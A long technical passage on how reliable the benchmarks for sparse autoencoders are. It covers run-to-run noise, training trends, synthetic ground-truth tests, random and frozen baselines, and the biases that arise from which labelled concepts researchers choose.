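For the first check, Chanin ran each test five times on one public SAE, from Gemma Scope, with about 65,000 latents for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Only the random seed changed, so any difference between runs was noise in the test. These are selected results:

| Test | Mean score | Standard deviation | Deviation as share of mean | Minimum reliable difference |
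|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, cause score | 0.676 | 0.019 | 2.8% | 0.075 |
| RAVEL, disentangle score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| SCR, 10 latents ablated | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents ablated | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 latents ablated | 0.345 | 0.010 | 2.8% | 0.039 |

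The last column gives the gap that two SAEs need before a single run of each is good evidence that one is better. If one run has a standard deviation of $s$, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,s$. For 95% confidence one would normally multiply this by 1.96, but five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$, so the multiplier has to be larger:

$$|\Delta|^{*} = 2.776 \times \sqrt{2}\,s \approx 3.93\,s$$

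Suppose one SAE scores 0.094 on TPP with 50 latents ablated and a new design scores 0.150. The new score is 60% higher, which would look like a large improvement in a results table. But the difference is 0.056 and the threshold is 0.083, so two runs of the same SAE could easily have differed by that much. Running the test five times on each SAE and comparing the averages would lower the threshold to about 0.031, and the same difference would then count as evidence. (The audit's appendix puts the multiplier for five runs at roughly 1.0, but its own formula gives 1.46, the value used here.)

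RAVEL's disentangle score varies much less between runs than the cause and isolation scores it averages. Both of those varied by more than 2%, so their errors must have nearly cancelled. Each run probably learns a slightly different mask, and a mask that swaps more latents changes the target attribute more often but also changes the other attributes more often.

Some results from earlier sections look reliable by this standard. With 10 latents ablated, the narrower and wider Gemma Scope SAEs had SCR scores of 0.29 and 0.17, a much larger difference than noise could explain. But the one-latent probing scores in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* ranged only from about 0.70 to 0.74 across all training budgets, which is barely more than the minimum reliable difference for a single pair.

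The thresholds are only a rule of thumb for other SAEs. When Chanin repeated the exercise on three more, the standard deviation of SCR with 500 latents ranged from 0.007 for a Llama-3.1-8B SAE to 0.060 for a GPT-2 small SAE.

### Following a test through training

The second check is whether scores move in the right direction, since a repeatable test can still measure the wrong thing. Chanin trained four SAEs with 32,768 latents each on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using 1.5 billion tokens for each. Two were BatchTopK and two were Matryoshka, with 50 or 100 latents active on average. The audit scored them at 27 points during training.

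Scores on both kinds of probing rose throughout, as did RAVEL's disentangle score and automated interpretability. TPP rose with 10 or fewer latents ablated, but both TPP and SCR fell for all four SAEs with 50 or more. With 10 latents ablated, SCR also fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. The faster decline amounts to about 0.09 over the period measured, on a test where the Gemma Scope SAE scored only 0.17.

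Karvonen and colleagues found the opposite when they introduced the two tests in 2024, with both scores rising on average during training. The two studies differ in several ways:

| | 2024 paper | 2026 audit |
|---|---|---|
| SAE designs | ReLU and TopK | BatchTopK and Matryoshka |
| Layer of Gemma-2-2B | 19 | 12 |
| Length of training | 200 million tokens | 1.5 billion tokens |
| Points measured | 0%, 1%, 10%, 31% and 100% of training | 27, with slopes starting at 100 million tokens |
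| Latents ablated | Up to 50, after a language model filtered them | 2 to 500, unfiltered |

The length of training may explain most of the disagreement. In the 2024 paper, SAEs reached 85% of their final SCR score within 20 million tokens. Chanin calculated the slopes only from 100 million tokens onwards, so the two periods hardly overlap. Both findings would be right if scores rose quickly at the start of training and then slowly fell. The audit excludes untrained SAEs from the analysis, so it overstates the result when it says the decline implies that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. The decline does imply that stopping training early could improve these scores.

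The scores may also have fallen because the SAEs got worse at what SCR and TPP measure. Training optimizes reconstruction and sparsity, and both can favour absorption, which makes a concept harder to remove cleanly. A falling score is therefore a reason to doubt the test, but it doesn't prove that the test is invalid.

### Telling similar autoencoders apart

The same training runs show whether a test can separate SAEs. Chanin divided the spread between the four SAEs' average scores by the size of the fluctuations between checkpoints. At a ratio of 1, picking the best SAE from one checkpoint is close to guessing. The ratio was 14.2 for squared reconstruction error, 5.4 to 6.6 for sae-probes, 4.2 for one-latent sparse probing, 2.6 for RAVEL's disentangle score and 1.0 for its cause score.

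These four SAEs were deliberately very different, whereas most papers compare a design with a slightly altered version of it. The audit therefore included a harder comparison of four Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in how many nested blocks of latents each training step used. Chanin trained every version three times from different random starting points, so the variation in a score can be divided among the version, the starting point and the checkpoint.

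Only seven of the 34 scores varied between versions by clearly more than chance. Four of them measure reconstruction or the share of latents that ever fire. The other three are sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five, and RAVEL's disentangle score. For one-latent sparse probing, the version accounted for 5% of the variation and the random starting point for 71%, so if someone trained each version only once, the highest scorer would win mostly by luck.

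The tests' rankings also agreed less when the SAEs were similar. The average rank correlation between tests fell from 0.44 across the very different SAEs to 0.08 across the similar ones, where the correlation between sparse probing with one latent and sparse probing with ten was −0.4. With only four SAEs to rank, a single correlation is weak evidence, but the drop in the average is stronger evidence.

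The tests may not be entirely at fault, because the four versions may be about equally good at isolating concepts, in which case no test should separate them. Reconstruction error ranked the versions in the same order from every starting point, but it is a poor guide to how well they isolate concepts, which is why other tests are needed.

### Activations with an answer key

Only the third check can show whether a high score goes with a better match to the true features, because it is the only one where anyone knows them. It uses Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's SynthSAEBench, which builds each artificial activation as a sum:

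$$x = b + \sum_{i=1}^{16384} s_i\,c_i\,f_i$$

Here $f_i$ is a random unit vector in 768 dimensions, $s_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if not, $c_i$ is the feature's strength, and $b$ is a fixed offset. About 34 features are present at a time. The most common features appear far more often than the rarest, roughly like words in a language.

Of the features, 10,880 form 128 trees that imitate families of concepts and create the conditions for absorption. Each tree has a root and three levels below it, with four children per parent, for a total of $1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85$ features. A child can be present only if its parent is, and at most one of a parent's children can be present. For example, an animal can be a dog or a bird, but not both.

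With every feature known, there are two direct measures of quality. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) compares directions. It pairs each latent with a different feature so that the total similarity is as high as possible, then averages the similarity over the $n$ pairs:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{pairs }(i,j)} |d_i \cdot f_j|$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, with length 1. The other measure is F1. It treats each latent as a detector for the feature it matches best, scores when it fires against when that feature is present, and averages over the latents.

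MCC and F1 can disagree. Suppose a latent has exactly the right direction and fires whenever its feature is present, but also fires on an equal number of inputs without the feature. It would contribute 1, the maximum, to MCC, but its precision would be 0.5 and its F1 would be 0.67.

Other researchers have begun to use the benchmark for similar measurements. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) tests a new training method by how well it recovers the known directions and the record of which features are present. The paper changes some standard settings, so its scores may not be comparable with those in other papers.

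### Rebuilding the tests

Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these activations, in five designs at seven levels of sparsity. Each has 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because an SAE for a real language model is presumably also too small to represent every feature. In the audit, each SAE is assumed to learn roughly the 4,096 most frequent features, and the other 12,288 serve as negative controls. An SAE has no latents left for them, so SAEs that are better at recovering features in general shouldn't score higher on a test of these features.

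Each test has a synthetic counterpart. For probing, the audit uses 92 yes-or-no questions, such as whether feature 1,347 is present. Some questions combine two or three features because a real label may also combine features. For example, "starts with L" might mean "capital L or lower-case l". For TPP, 60 groups of four sibling features replace the professions. For SCR, two features from different trees replace profession and gender, and a classifier trains on examples where both are present or both are absent. SCR has no negative control because rare features almost never occur together.

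The audit then ranks the 35 SAEs by test score and by true quality, and compares the two orders. A rank correlation of 1 means they are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other:

| Test | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probing, single features, 1 latent | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Probing, combined features, 16 latents | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| Probing, single features beyond the SAE's capacity, 16 latents | 0.19 | −0.37 |
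| TPP, 10 latents ablated | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, features beyond the SAE's capacity, 10 latents ablated | 0.42 | −0.03 |
| SCR, 10 latents ablated | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR, 100 latents ablated | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| SCR, 500 latents ablated | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Probing scores track SAE quality best. They track MCC more closely than they track F1, probably because a probe can set its own threshold, so a latent that fires too often can still score well. With 16 latents, however, probes detected single features with over 99% accuracy on nearly every trained SAE, although the SAEs' MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Scores that high can't separate good SAEs from mediocre ones. Probing scores on real language models are usually well below this level, at least with one latent.

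TPP with 10 latents has no relation to MCC, and it tracks quality better on features the SAE is supposed to lack than on those it should have. SCR with 10 latents tracks quality nearly as well as one-latent probing, but with 100 or 500 latents, better SAEs tend to get lower scores.

### A perfect dictionary in the middle of the ranking

The audit also includes an SAE that Chanin built by hand, with the first 4,096 true features as its decoder directions and their true activations as its activations. Its MCC and F1 are therefore both exactly 1, but it ranks below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on SCR with 10 latents.

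A likely reason is that the test always ablates the same number of latents. In the perfect dictionary, an unwanted feature has one latent, so ablating 10 also removes nine latents for other features, some of which the classifier may need. An SAE that spreads the unwanted feature over several latents loses fewer latents for other features and can score higher. The same mechanism would explain why SCR starts to give better SAEs lower scores as the number of ablations grows. It might also explain why TPP rose during training with 10 or fewer latents ablated and fell with 50 or more, if training gathers each concept into fewer latents. But it can't explain why SCR fell for the BatchTopK SAEs even with two latents ablated.

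If this explanation is right, the fixed number is part of the problem, and a version of SCR that stopped once the unwanted cue was gone might do better. Chanin advises against using either SCR or TPP as they stand.

Dropping them would leave a gap, as another experiment in the audit shows. Chanin took a real Gemma Scope SAE and shuffled its decoder directions, so that each latent fired on the same inputs as before but added some other latent's direction to the reconstruction. Such an SAE is useless for describing how the model represents anything. These are the scores, with random encoder weights for comparison:

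| SAE | Sparse probing, 5 latents | Sae-probes, 5 latents | SCR, 10 latents | TPP, 10 latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 | 0.881 | 0.208 | 0.046 | 0.697 |
| Decoder directions shuffled | 0.857 | 0.881 | −0.002 | 0.004 | 0.290 |
| Random weights, same L0 | 0.744 | 0.745 | −0.002 | 0.002 | 0.291 |

Neither version of probing uses the decoder, so neither could detect the damage. Automated interpretability couldn't either, and scored 0.790 before and after. The scores for SCR, TPP and RAVEL all collapsed. Of the known-variable tests in the audit, someone who followed the advice would have only RAVEL to check what the latents write. RAVEL is also the only one of those tests that has not had the third check, because it needs a language model to answer questions about entities such as Paris, and the artificial activations come without one.

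The bottom row also shows that the baseline for probing is far above 0.5. An SAE with random weights scored 0.744 with five latents, so a score of 0.80 is less impressive than it sounds.

### What artificial features leave out

Every SynthSAEBench feature is a single direction, so an SAE design that fails there is unlikely to work on a language model. This inference is weaker when testing a benchmark instead of an SAE design. Probing tracks quality here, but it might not if a concept lies along a circle, as weekdays do. SCR might work better on real concepts than on artificial ones, because a language model probably spreads gender over many features, which would make ablating 10 latents less excessive than it is for a feature with one direction.

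The results also depend on the artificial data. Chanin repeated the tests on three variants, with features that were rarer, more frequent or more variable in strength, and trained five SAEs on each. SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 across the variants. These figures are rough, because with five SAEs, swapping two neighbours in the ranking changes the correlation by 0.1. Probing's negative control failed on two of the variants, where scores on features beyond the SAE's capacity rose with the SAE's general quality (correlations of about 0.7). When such features are frequent enough, a probe can apparently detect them through latents for other features that tend to occur with them.

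Even when the true features are known, studies disagree about which design is best. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best of the five designs they tried, despite poor reconstruction, which fits SAEBench's results on language models. When Korznikov and colleagues trained four designs on the same benchmark, Matryoshka came last. With 20 active latents, the average similarity between a feature and its closest latent was 0.31 for Matryoshka, 0.32 for BatchTopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU and 0.64 for TopK. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't test plain TopK, but they ranked BatchTopK below Matryoshka. The two studies used different measures and training settings. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also attribute a weakness of Matryoshka SAEs at low L0 to latents that never fire, so how carefully someone trains an SAE may matter as much as its design.

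### Autoencoders with random parts

Comparison with a deliberately bad SAE offers another kind of check, and it works on real language models. If a test measures how well an SAE has learned the model's features, an SAE that was barely allowed to learn should do badly. After finding on artificial data that SAEs can reconstruct well and still miss most of the features, Korznikov and colleagues trained three kinds of handicapped SAE on Gemma-2-2B:

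- In the frozen decoder, every decoder direction keeps its random starting value, and only the encoder learns.
- In the frozen encoder, the encoder directions stay random. The SAE can learn only the thresholds at which its latents fire and what they then add.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each decoder direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its starting value must stay at 0.8 or above.

The main experiments used layer 12, with 73,728 latents and 500 million training tokens. These are the averages over three runs for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160:

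| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The paper's summary reports that its baselines match trained SAEs on probing (0.69 against 0.72) and on attribute editing with RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72). Both comparisons are accurate, but they use different baselines. The frozen decoder gets 0.69 on probing but only 0.55 on RAVEL, while the soft-frozen decoder gets 0.66 on probing and 0.73 on RAVEL. No single baseline comes close to the trained SAEs on both tests, and all of them fall further behind when the probe can use five latents. Picking the best of several baselines for each test also inflates the baseline scores.

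The statistical tests in the paper's appendix support trained SAEs more strongly than its summary does. Across two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, trained SAEs were significantly better than a handicapped one in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. With three runs each, a nonsignificant difference is weak evidence that the two are equal. On one-latent probing, for instance, the trained SAEs' standard deviation was 0.026, about as large as the gap between 0.69 and 0.72.

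Some of the near-ties can't show whether training helps, because the trained SAEs failed the test too. On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.51 on RAVEL and the frozen ones scored 0.49. An edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5, so neither the trained nor the frozen SAEs could separate the attributes at this layer. On Llama-3-8B, the trained SAE reached only 0.53.

Korznikov and colleagues likewise present their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not as a verdict against SAEs. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design train the three baselines alongside it and interpret the gap between them on each test separately. The same caution applies to TopK, whose large lead in recovering artificial features didn't carry over to Gemma-2-2B. There, its handicapped versions came about as close to the trained one as they did for the other designs.

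### How random is a soft-frozen direction?

The soft-frozen decoder's RAVEL score is the most surprising result in the table, and how to interpret it depends on how much such a decoder can learn. Korznikov and colleagues argue that it can learn very little. A latent can point exactly along a feature only if the feature lies within the region around that latent's starting direction. With 73,728 latents in 2,304 dimensions, they put the chance of this for any given feature below $10^{-315}$.

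That rules out an exact match, but a partial one could still be useful. If $r$ is a latent's starting direction and $\tau$ the required similarity, the trained direction can be

$$d = \tau\,r + \sqrt{1-\tau^2}\;v$$

where $v$ is any direction of length 1 perpendicular to $r$. With $\tau = 0.8$, the second coefficient is 0.6. A latent can therefore reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 to nearly any feature, when two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The encoder is free to learn as well, so training also decides which inputs the latent fires on.

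The researchers also tried stricter limits, which lets us see what happens as the learned part shrinks:

| Required similarity to start | Largest learned part | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fully trained) | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Fixed at start | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

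They stress that the scores drop little between 0.80 and 0.95. The last step seems more informative. When the directions lose the last 0.31 of freedom, RAVEL drops from 0.68 to 0.56, most of the way to the score for doing nothing. So RAVEL is sensitive to whether the decoder has learned anything, but a small learned part is apparently enough for most of the score. The test is poor at distinguishing a decoder with roughly the right directions from one with exactly the right directions. One-latent probing barely changes, as expected of a test that doesn't use the decoder.

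The researchers chose 0.8 because, after a tenth of its training, an unrestricted JumpReLU SAE's decoder directions still had a similarity of around 0.8 to their starting values. Its explained variance had already reached 0.82 by then, close to its final 0.86. The researchers suggest that SAEs may achieve most of their reconstruction through small adjustments to random directions, but they don't claim to have confirmed this. If they are right, the soft-frozen SAE scores well because fully trained SAEs learn less than people assume, and the test scores correctly reflect how similar the two are.

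### Random language models and untrained dictionaries

Researchers can also randomize the language model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models of many sizes whose weights they had randomized in several ways. These models have no learned concepts for an SAE to find. Yet in many settings, their SAEs had reconstruction and automated interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs for the trained models. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely using randomized models as a baseline and measuring how abstract a latent's concept is.

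One commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* accepts the result but attributes part of it to the particular method used to describe the latents. They are also not surprised that SAEs learn features of the data instead of the model. Even a random network passes on which words are in the text, and a latent that fires on one word is easy to describe.

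Known-variable tests do better in this comparison than automated interpretability does. SAEBench's experiment with a random Pythia-1B suggests that one-latent probing and SCR depend on something the language model has learned, although the random model's SAEs scored higher on TPP than the trained model's.

The most recent challenge comes from dictionaries that need no training. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (June 2026) described a way to build one from the language model's own weights. Their method uses only the sign of each coordinate of an activation. A concept is a set of coordinates that tend to keep the same signs across related words, and its activation is the share of those coordinates with the expected sign. Without running the model on any text, they extracted 16,000 concepts from the matrix that Gemma 3 4B uses to turn its final activations into predictions.

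They compared this dictionary with a Gemma Scope SAE of about the same size, on four sparse probing datasets:

| Latents or concepts in the probe | Trained SAE | Untrained dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 | 0.837 |
| 5 | 0.940 | 0.921 |
| 20 | 0.949 | 0.945 |
| 50 | 0.944 | 0.946 |

Subtracting the model's average activation on ordinary text first shrank the gap at one latent from 0.059 to 0.018 on the two datasets where this was tried. At an early layer, though, the untrained dictionary still scored lower than the SAE whenever more than one latent was used. On TPP, the SAE scored higher with one or two units ablated, the two were level with 5 to 20, and the dictionary scored higher with 50 (0.044 against 0.027). That last result deserves little weight because TPP did poorly in the audit.

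Unlike a random baseline, this one takes its concepts from trained weights. When Nalagatla and colleagues applied their method to three models with random weights, it found almost none of the 175 concepts they looked for. A tie between this baseline and an SAE therefore raises the question of how much the SAE's training adds to structure already visible in the model's coordinates, which is close to Cammarata's argument about neurons. It doesn't show that probing rewards meaningless dictionaries. With 50 units in the probe, training seems to add nothing. With one unit, which is the closest probing comes to testing whether a concept has its own latent, the trained SAE still does better, though part of its advantage depends on which average the researchers subtract.

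## What the choice of concepts hides

Even if a test's scores are repeatable and track the true features of artificial data, they cover only the concepts that researchers included in the test. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that labelled concepts are a small sample of what a language model encodes. That would be no great problem if the sample were random, but most of the ways researchers choose concepts favour those that an SAE is likely to have learned.

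### Five filters

A concept has to meet five conditions before it can enter a test:

| Condition | What drops out | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| People have a name for it | Properties that only the model uses | Unknown |
| Someone has labelled it | Properties that take judgement or a long context to recognise, such as deception | Too high, though wrong labels lower it |
| Examples are plentiful | Rare concepts | Too high |
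| The model represents it | Facts the model never learned, and some it half learned | Fairer, but somewhat too high |
| A linear probe can read it | Features that are faint or stored nonlinearly | Too high |

A labelled test can only cover concepts that people have named, and nobody knows how much this matters. An SAE may have good latents for the properties that only the model uses, or it may miss them all, and its score on the test would be the same.

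Labels usually exist because somebody needed them for another purpose. The 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues collected include spam messages, IT helpdesk tickets, medical texts sorted by type of cancer, and athletes sorted by sport. A few words are often enough to identify such categories, which is less true of deception.

The need for examples excludes the most features. Each of SAEBench's probing tasks uses 5,000 texts, and at least a fifth of them must have the property, so a task needs at least 1,000 positive examples. For a concept that appears in one text out of a million, researchers would have to search about a billion texts to find 1,000. Even within a category, researchers tend to pick the common members. Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks on US states cover California, Texas and Florida, the three most populous, and their tasks on athletes cover American football, basketball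 and baseball.

A test is fairer when it leaves out what the language model never learned, as SAEBench's comparison of two models shows. Reconstruction trends were consistent between Pythia-160M and the larger Gemma-2-2B, but the patterns for SCR, TPP, sparse probing and absorption differed substantially. SAEBench bases its main comparisons on Gemma-2-2B because Pythia-160M may represent the labelled concepts only weakly. Even Gemma-2-2B did well enough on only one of the existing question sets for the unlearning test.

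Using a more capable model doesn't remove the problem. Gemma-2-2B presumably also has concepts it has only partly learned, and a test of spelling and professions includes few of them. SAEBench's version of RAVEL keeps only the 500 entities and 90 prompt templates on which the language model answers most accurately. Those entities are probably the most famous ones, which the SAE has also seen most often in training.

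The requirement for a working probe has a similar effect. SAEBench scores absorption only on words whose first letter the probe identifies correctly, because it would be unfair to require the latents to detect a letter that the probe can't. A stricter version could drop every letter whose probe falls below a chosen F1. But a probe is most likely to fail where the letter is weakly represented in the activations, and SAEs tend to miss weaker features, as Makelov and colleagues found with occlusion. Both rules therefore exclude some of the cases that are hardest for an SAE.

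### How the mix of concepts sets the score

A short calculation shows how large the effect of frequency could be. Divide the model's features into bands by how often they occur. Let $r_b$ be the SAE's recall in band $b$, which here means the share of the band's features for which it has a good latent. If $p_b$ is the band's share of all the model's features and $w_b$ its share of the concepts in the test, then

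$$R_{\text{true}} = \sum_b p_b\,r_b, \qquad R_{\text{test}} = \sum_b w_b\,r_b$$

and the error is

$$R_{\text{test}} - R_{\text{true}} = \sum_b (w_b - p_b)\,r_b$$

The test is therefore accurate only if its mix of concepts matches the model's, or if the SAE does equally well in every band. The formula also assumes that the test's concepts are typical of their band, which the other filters make unlikely.

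Take an invented model in which 1% of the features are common, 19% are middling and 80% are rare. SAE A has a recall of 0.95 on common features, 0.50 on middling ones and 0.05 on rare ones, so its true recall is

$$0.01 \times 0.95 + 0.19 \times 0.50 + 0.80 \times 0.05 \approx 0.14$$

A test that draws 90% of its concepts from the common band and 10% from the middling band would report

$$0.90 \times 0.95 + 0.10 \times 0.50 \approx 0.91$$

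The test can also put SAEs in the wrong order. Here are two other invented SAEs for the same model:

| SAE | Recall, common | Recall, middling | Recall, rare | Test score | True recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.14 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.11 |

B has good latents for three times as many rare features as A, but the test can't distinguish between them. C has no good latents for rare features, yet it scores highest.

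Reweighting the results can't fix such a test, because it contains no rare concepts. Its data are consistent with any recall on rare features from 0 to 1, so SAE A's true recall could be anywhere between 0.10 and 0.90.

The right way to calculate true recall depends on the purpose. The calculation gives every feature equal weight, which suits someone checking whether an SAE would reveal a rare but dangerous behaviour. Someone explaining a typical sentence should weight each feature by how often it occurs. If each common feature occurred 1,000 times as often as a rare one, and each middling feature 30 times as often, SAE A would cover about 75% of the occurrences. A test full of common concepts is much less misleading for that purpose.

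### Boroughs, elements and the frequency of a concept

SAE training should favour common features. Suppose a feature has strength 1 and is present in a share $p$ of inputs. Without a latent for it, the SAE has a squared error of 1 whenever the feature occurs. With a perfect latent, the only loss is the sparsity penalty $\lambda$, so the latent lowers the average loss by $p(1-\lambda)$. If the SAE has $N$ latents and each feature needs one, the loss is lowest when the latents represent the $N$ most frequent features. A feature that fills several dimensions could take up many latents, leaving even fewer for rare features.

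Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data fitted this expectation, since nearly all the features their SAEs recovered were among the most frequent. On a real language model, researchers can check an SAE against a complete list of concepts the model is known to have. Anthropic did this in 2024 with SAEs of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could name every London borough, and dozens of streets in many of them, but in the largest SAE the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. A larger SAE also had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller one lacked. In general, the more often a concept appeared in the training text, the more likely it was to have a latent.

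The figure for boroughs measures recall only approximately. A model that can list the boroughs doesn't necessarily have a separate feature for each one, and it may represent some of the missing 40% as combinations of other features. A latent that responds to Camden may also miss some mentions of it. Anthropic's researchers found it easier to check whether the text a latent fires on fits its description than to measure how reliably the latent fires on text that fits.

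The forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* makes a related distinction. Anthropic measures specificity, the probability that a concept is present when its latent fires. The post focuses more on the probability that an SAE finds an important feature at all. Its author took 22 safety-relevant latents from the SAE with 1 million latents, looked for them in the one with 34 million, and counted only 7 that recurred in some related form. The count is rough because it depends on one reader's judgement of which latents are related. Still, we might have expected an SAE with 34 times as many latents to keep most of what the smaller one had found.

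The famous examples in SAE research come from starting with latents instead of concepts. Researchers noticed Anthropic's latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, which responds strongly to descriptions of the bridge in several languages, and then confirmed what it meant. This procedure can show how well the latents it finds track their concepts, but only a search that starts from concepts, as with the boroughs, can show how many latents are missing.

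### When 113 tasks are 60 families

A long list of tasks can also cover fewer kinds of concept than its length suggests. Of Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks, 21 involve detecting whether a text contains a particular two-word phrase, such as "living room", "credit card" or "blood pressure". Three more are about which borough of New York a place is in, and six are about a person's occupation. An SAE that does well on one of these tasks will probably do well on similar ones, so another task of the same kind adds less evidence than a task about a new kind of concept would.

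*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) allowed for this by sorting the 113 tasks into 60 families. The paper introduces a training objective meant to preserve whatever linear probes can read from the original activations. On GPT-2 small, SAEs trained with it distorted these readings 10.6–11.4% less than ordinary SAEs with about the same reconstruction error. Deshpande then tested whether the objective also concentrates labelled concepts in fewer latents by comparing one pair of SAEs on Pythia-160M, using probes with five latents.

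Deshpande averaged each task over ten probe runs, then averaged the tasks in each family and weighted the families equally. To estimate the uncertainty, Deshpande redrew 60 families at random 10,000 times, keeping each family's tasks together. The new SAE's AUC was 0.0039 lower on average (95% interval 0.0012 to 0.0069). The average doesn't show that the families split almost evenly, with the new SAE doing better on 29 and worse on the other 31.

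Grouping changes both the average and the interval. If the 21 phrase tasks formed one family, they would make up less than 2% of a family average, compared with 19% of an average over tasks. As for the interval, suppose the families were equal in size and the tasks in each one always rose and fell together. The 113 tasks would then carry no more information than 60, and an analysis that treated them as independent would give an interval too narrow by a factor of

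$$\sqrt{113/60} \approx 1.37$$

Redrawing families accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of concepts. Deshpande trained one pair of SAEs and warns that the result applies only to that pair. Another random start could reverse such a small difference, because starting points strongly affected one-latent scores in Chanin's audit. The comparison also uses Pythia-160M, the model on which Karvonen and colleagues distrust these concepts.

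The same overlap occurs between tests. Matryoshka SAEs scored best on all five of SAEBench's known-variable metrics, but these results are not five separate confirmations, because sparse probing, SCR and TPP all use the same professional biographies and Amazon reviews. If Matryoshka SAEs happen to suit professions and product categories, that could raise their scores on all three.

### What one success or failure is worth

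Because the filters favour easy concepts, failures and successes don't carry equal weight. An invented example shows the difference. Suppose we think an SAE is equally likely to be good or poor in general, and we test it on one concept:

| Concept | Chance that a good SAE succeeds | Chance that a poor SAE succeeds | Probability that it is good after a success | Probability that it is good after a failure |
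|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Hard | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.39 |

When an SAE succeeds on the easy concept, we learn little about its quality, since most poor SAEs succeed too. We learn much more when it fails, because a good SAE would hardly ever fail. For the hard concept, success is more informative than failure. A benchmark of common, clearly labelled concepts is therefore better for detecting bad SAEs than for confirming that an SAE is good.

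This argument depends on knowing which concepts are easy for an SAE, and concepts that are easy for people may not be easy for an SAE. People and probes identify first letters easily, but many different words start with each letter, so absorption has many chances to occur. If letters are unusually hard, an SAE that fails on them might still do well on most other concepts.

In Dalili and Mahdavi's experiments, whether absorption was higher on letters or on families of concepts such as weekdays and countries depended on the SAE. Their main subspace-aware SAE for GPT-2 had less absorption on letters, but a smaller and sparser version, with an L0 of 30, had 14.9% on letters and 7.9% on families. Absorption on letters is therefore neither a worst case nor a best case for other concepts.

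In Google DeepMind's experiment, the SAE probes failed on harmful intent. This failure matters more in practice than a missing feature for a letter, but it is similarly hard to weigh because harmful intent may not be a single feature.

### Concepts taken from the SAE's own labels

Some benchmarks choose concepts in a way that directly favours SAEs. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting concepts and for steering, which means making a model bring a chosen concept into its answers. Its concepts were sampled from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, 500 for each of two layers in the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The test therefore includes only concepts that some latent appeared to represent, so it can't reveal what the SAE has missed.

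For each concept, a language model wrote 144 training examples for the methods that learn from labels, half of them expressing the concept. The detection test also included harder negative examples, which used a related word in a different sense. In the steering test, a language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that scored 0 on any of them scored 0 overall.

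SAEs were not competitive on either task, even though the choice of concepts favoured them. For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by finetuning. For detection, the best methods included taking the difference between the average activations with and without the concept. Because the concepts came from the SAEs' own latents, these results are stronger evidence against SAEs as tools for these two tasks.

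The descriptions can also be wrong, which creates a second bias in the opposite direction. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that picked out places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, although its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A benchmark that relied on this description would test the latent on researchers and give the SAE a lower score because of an error by the model that wrote the description.

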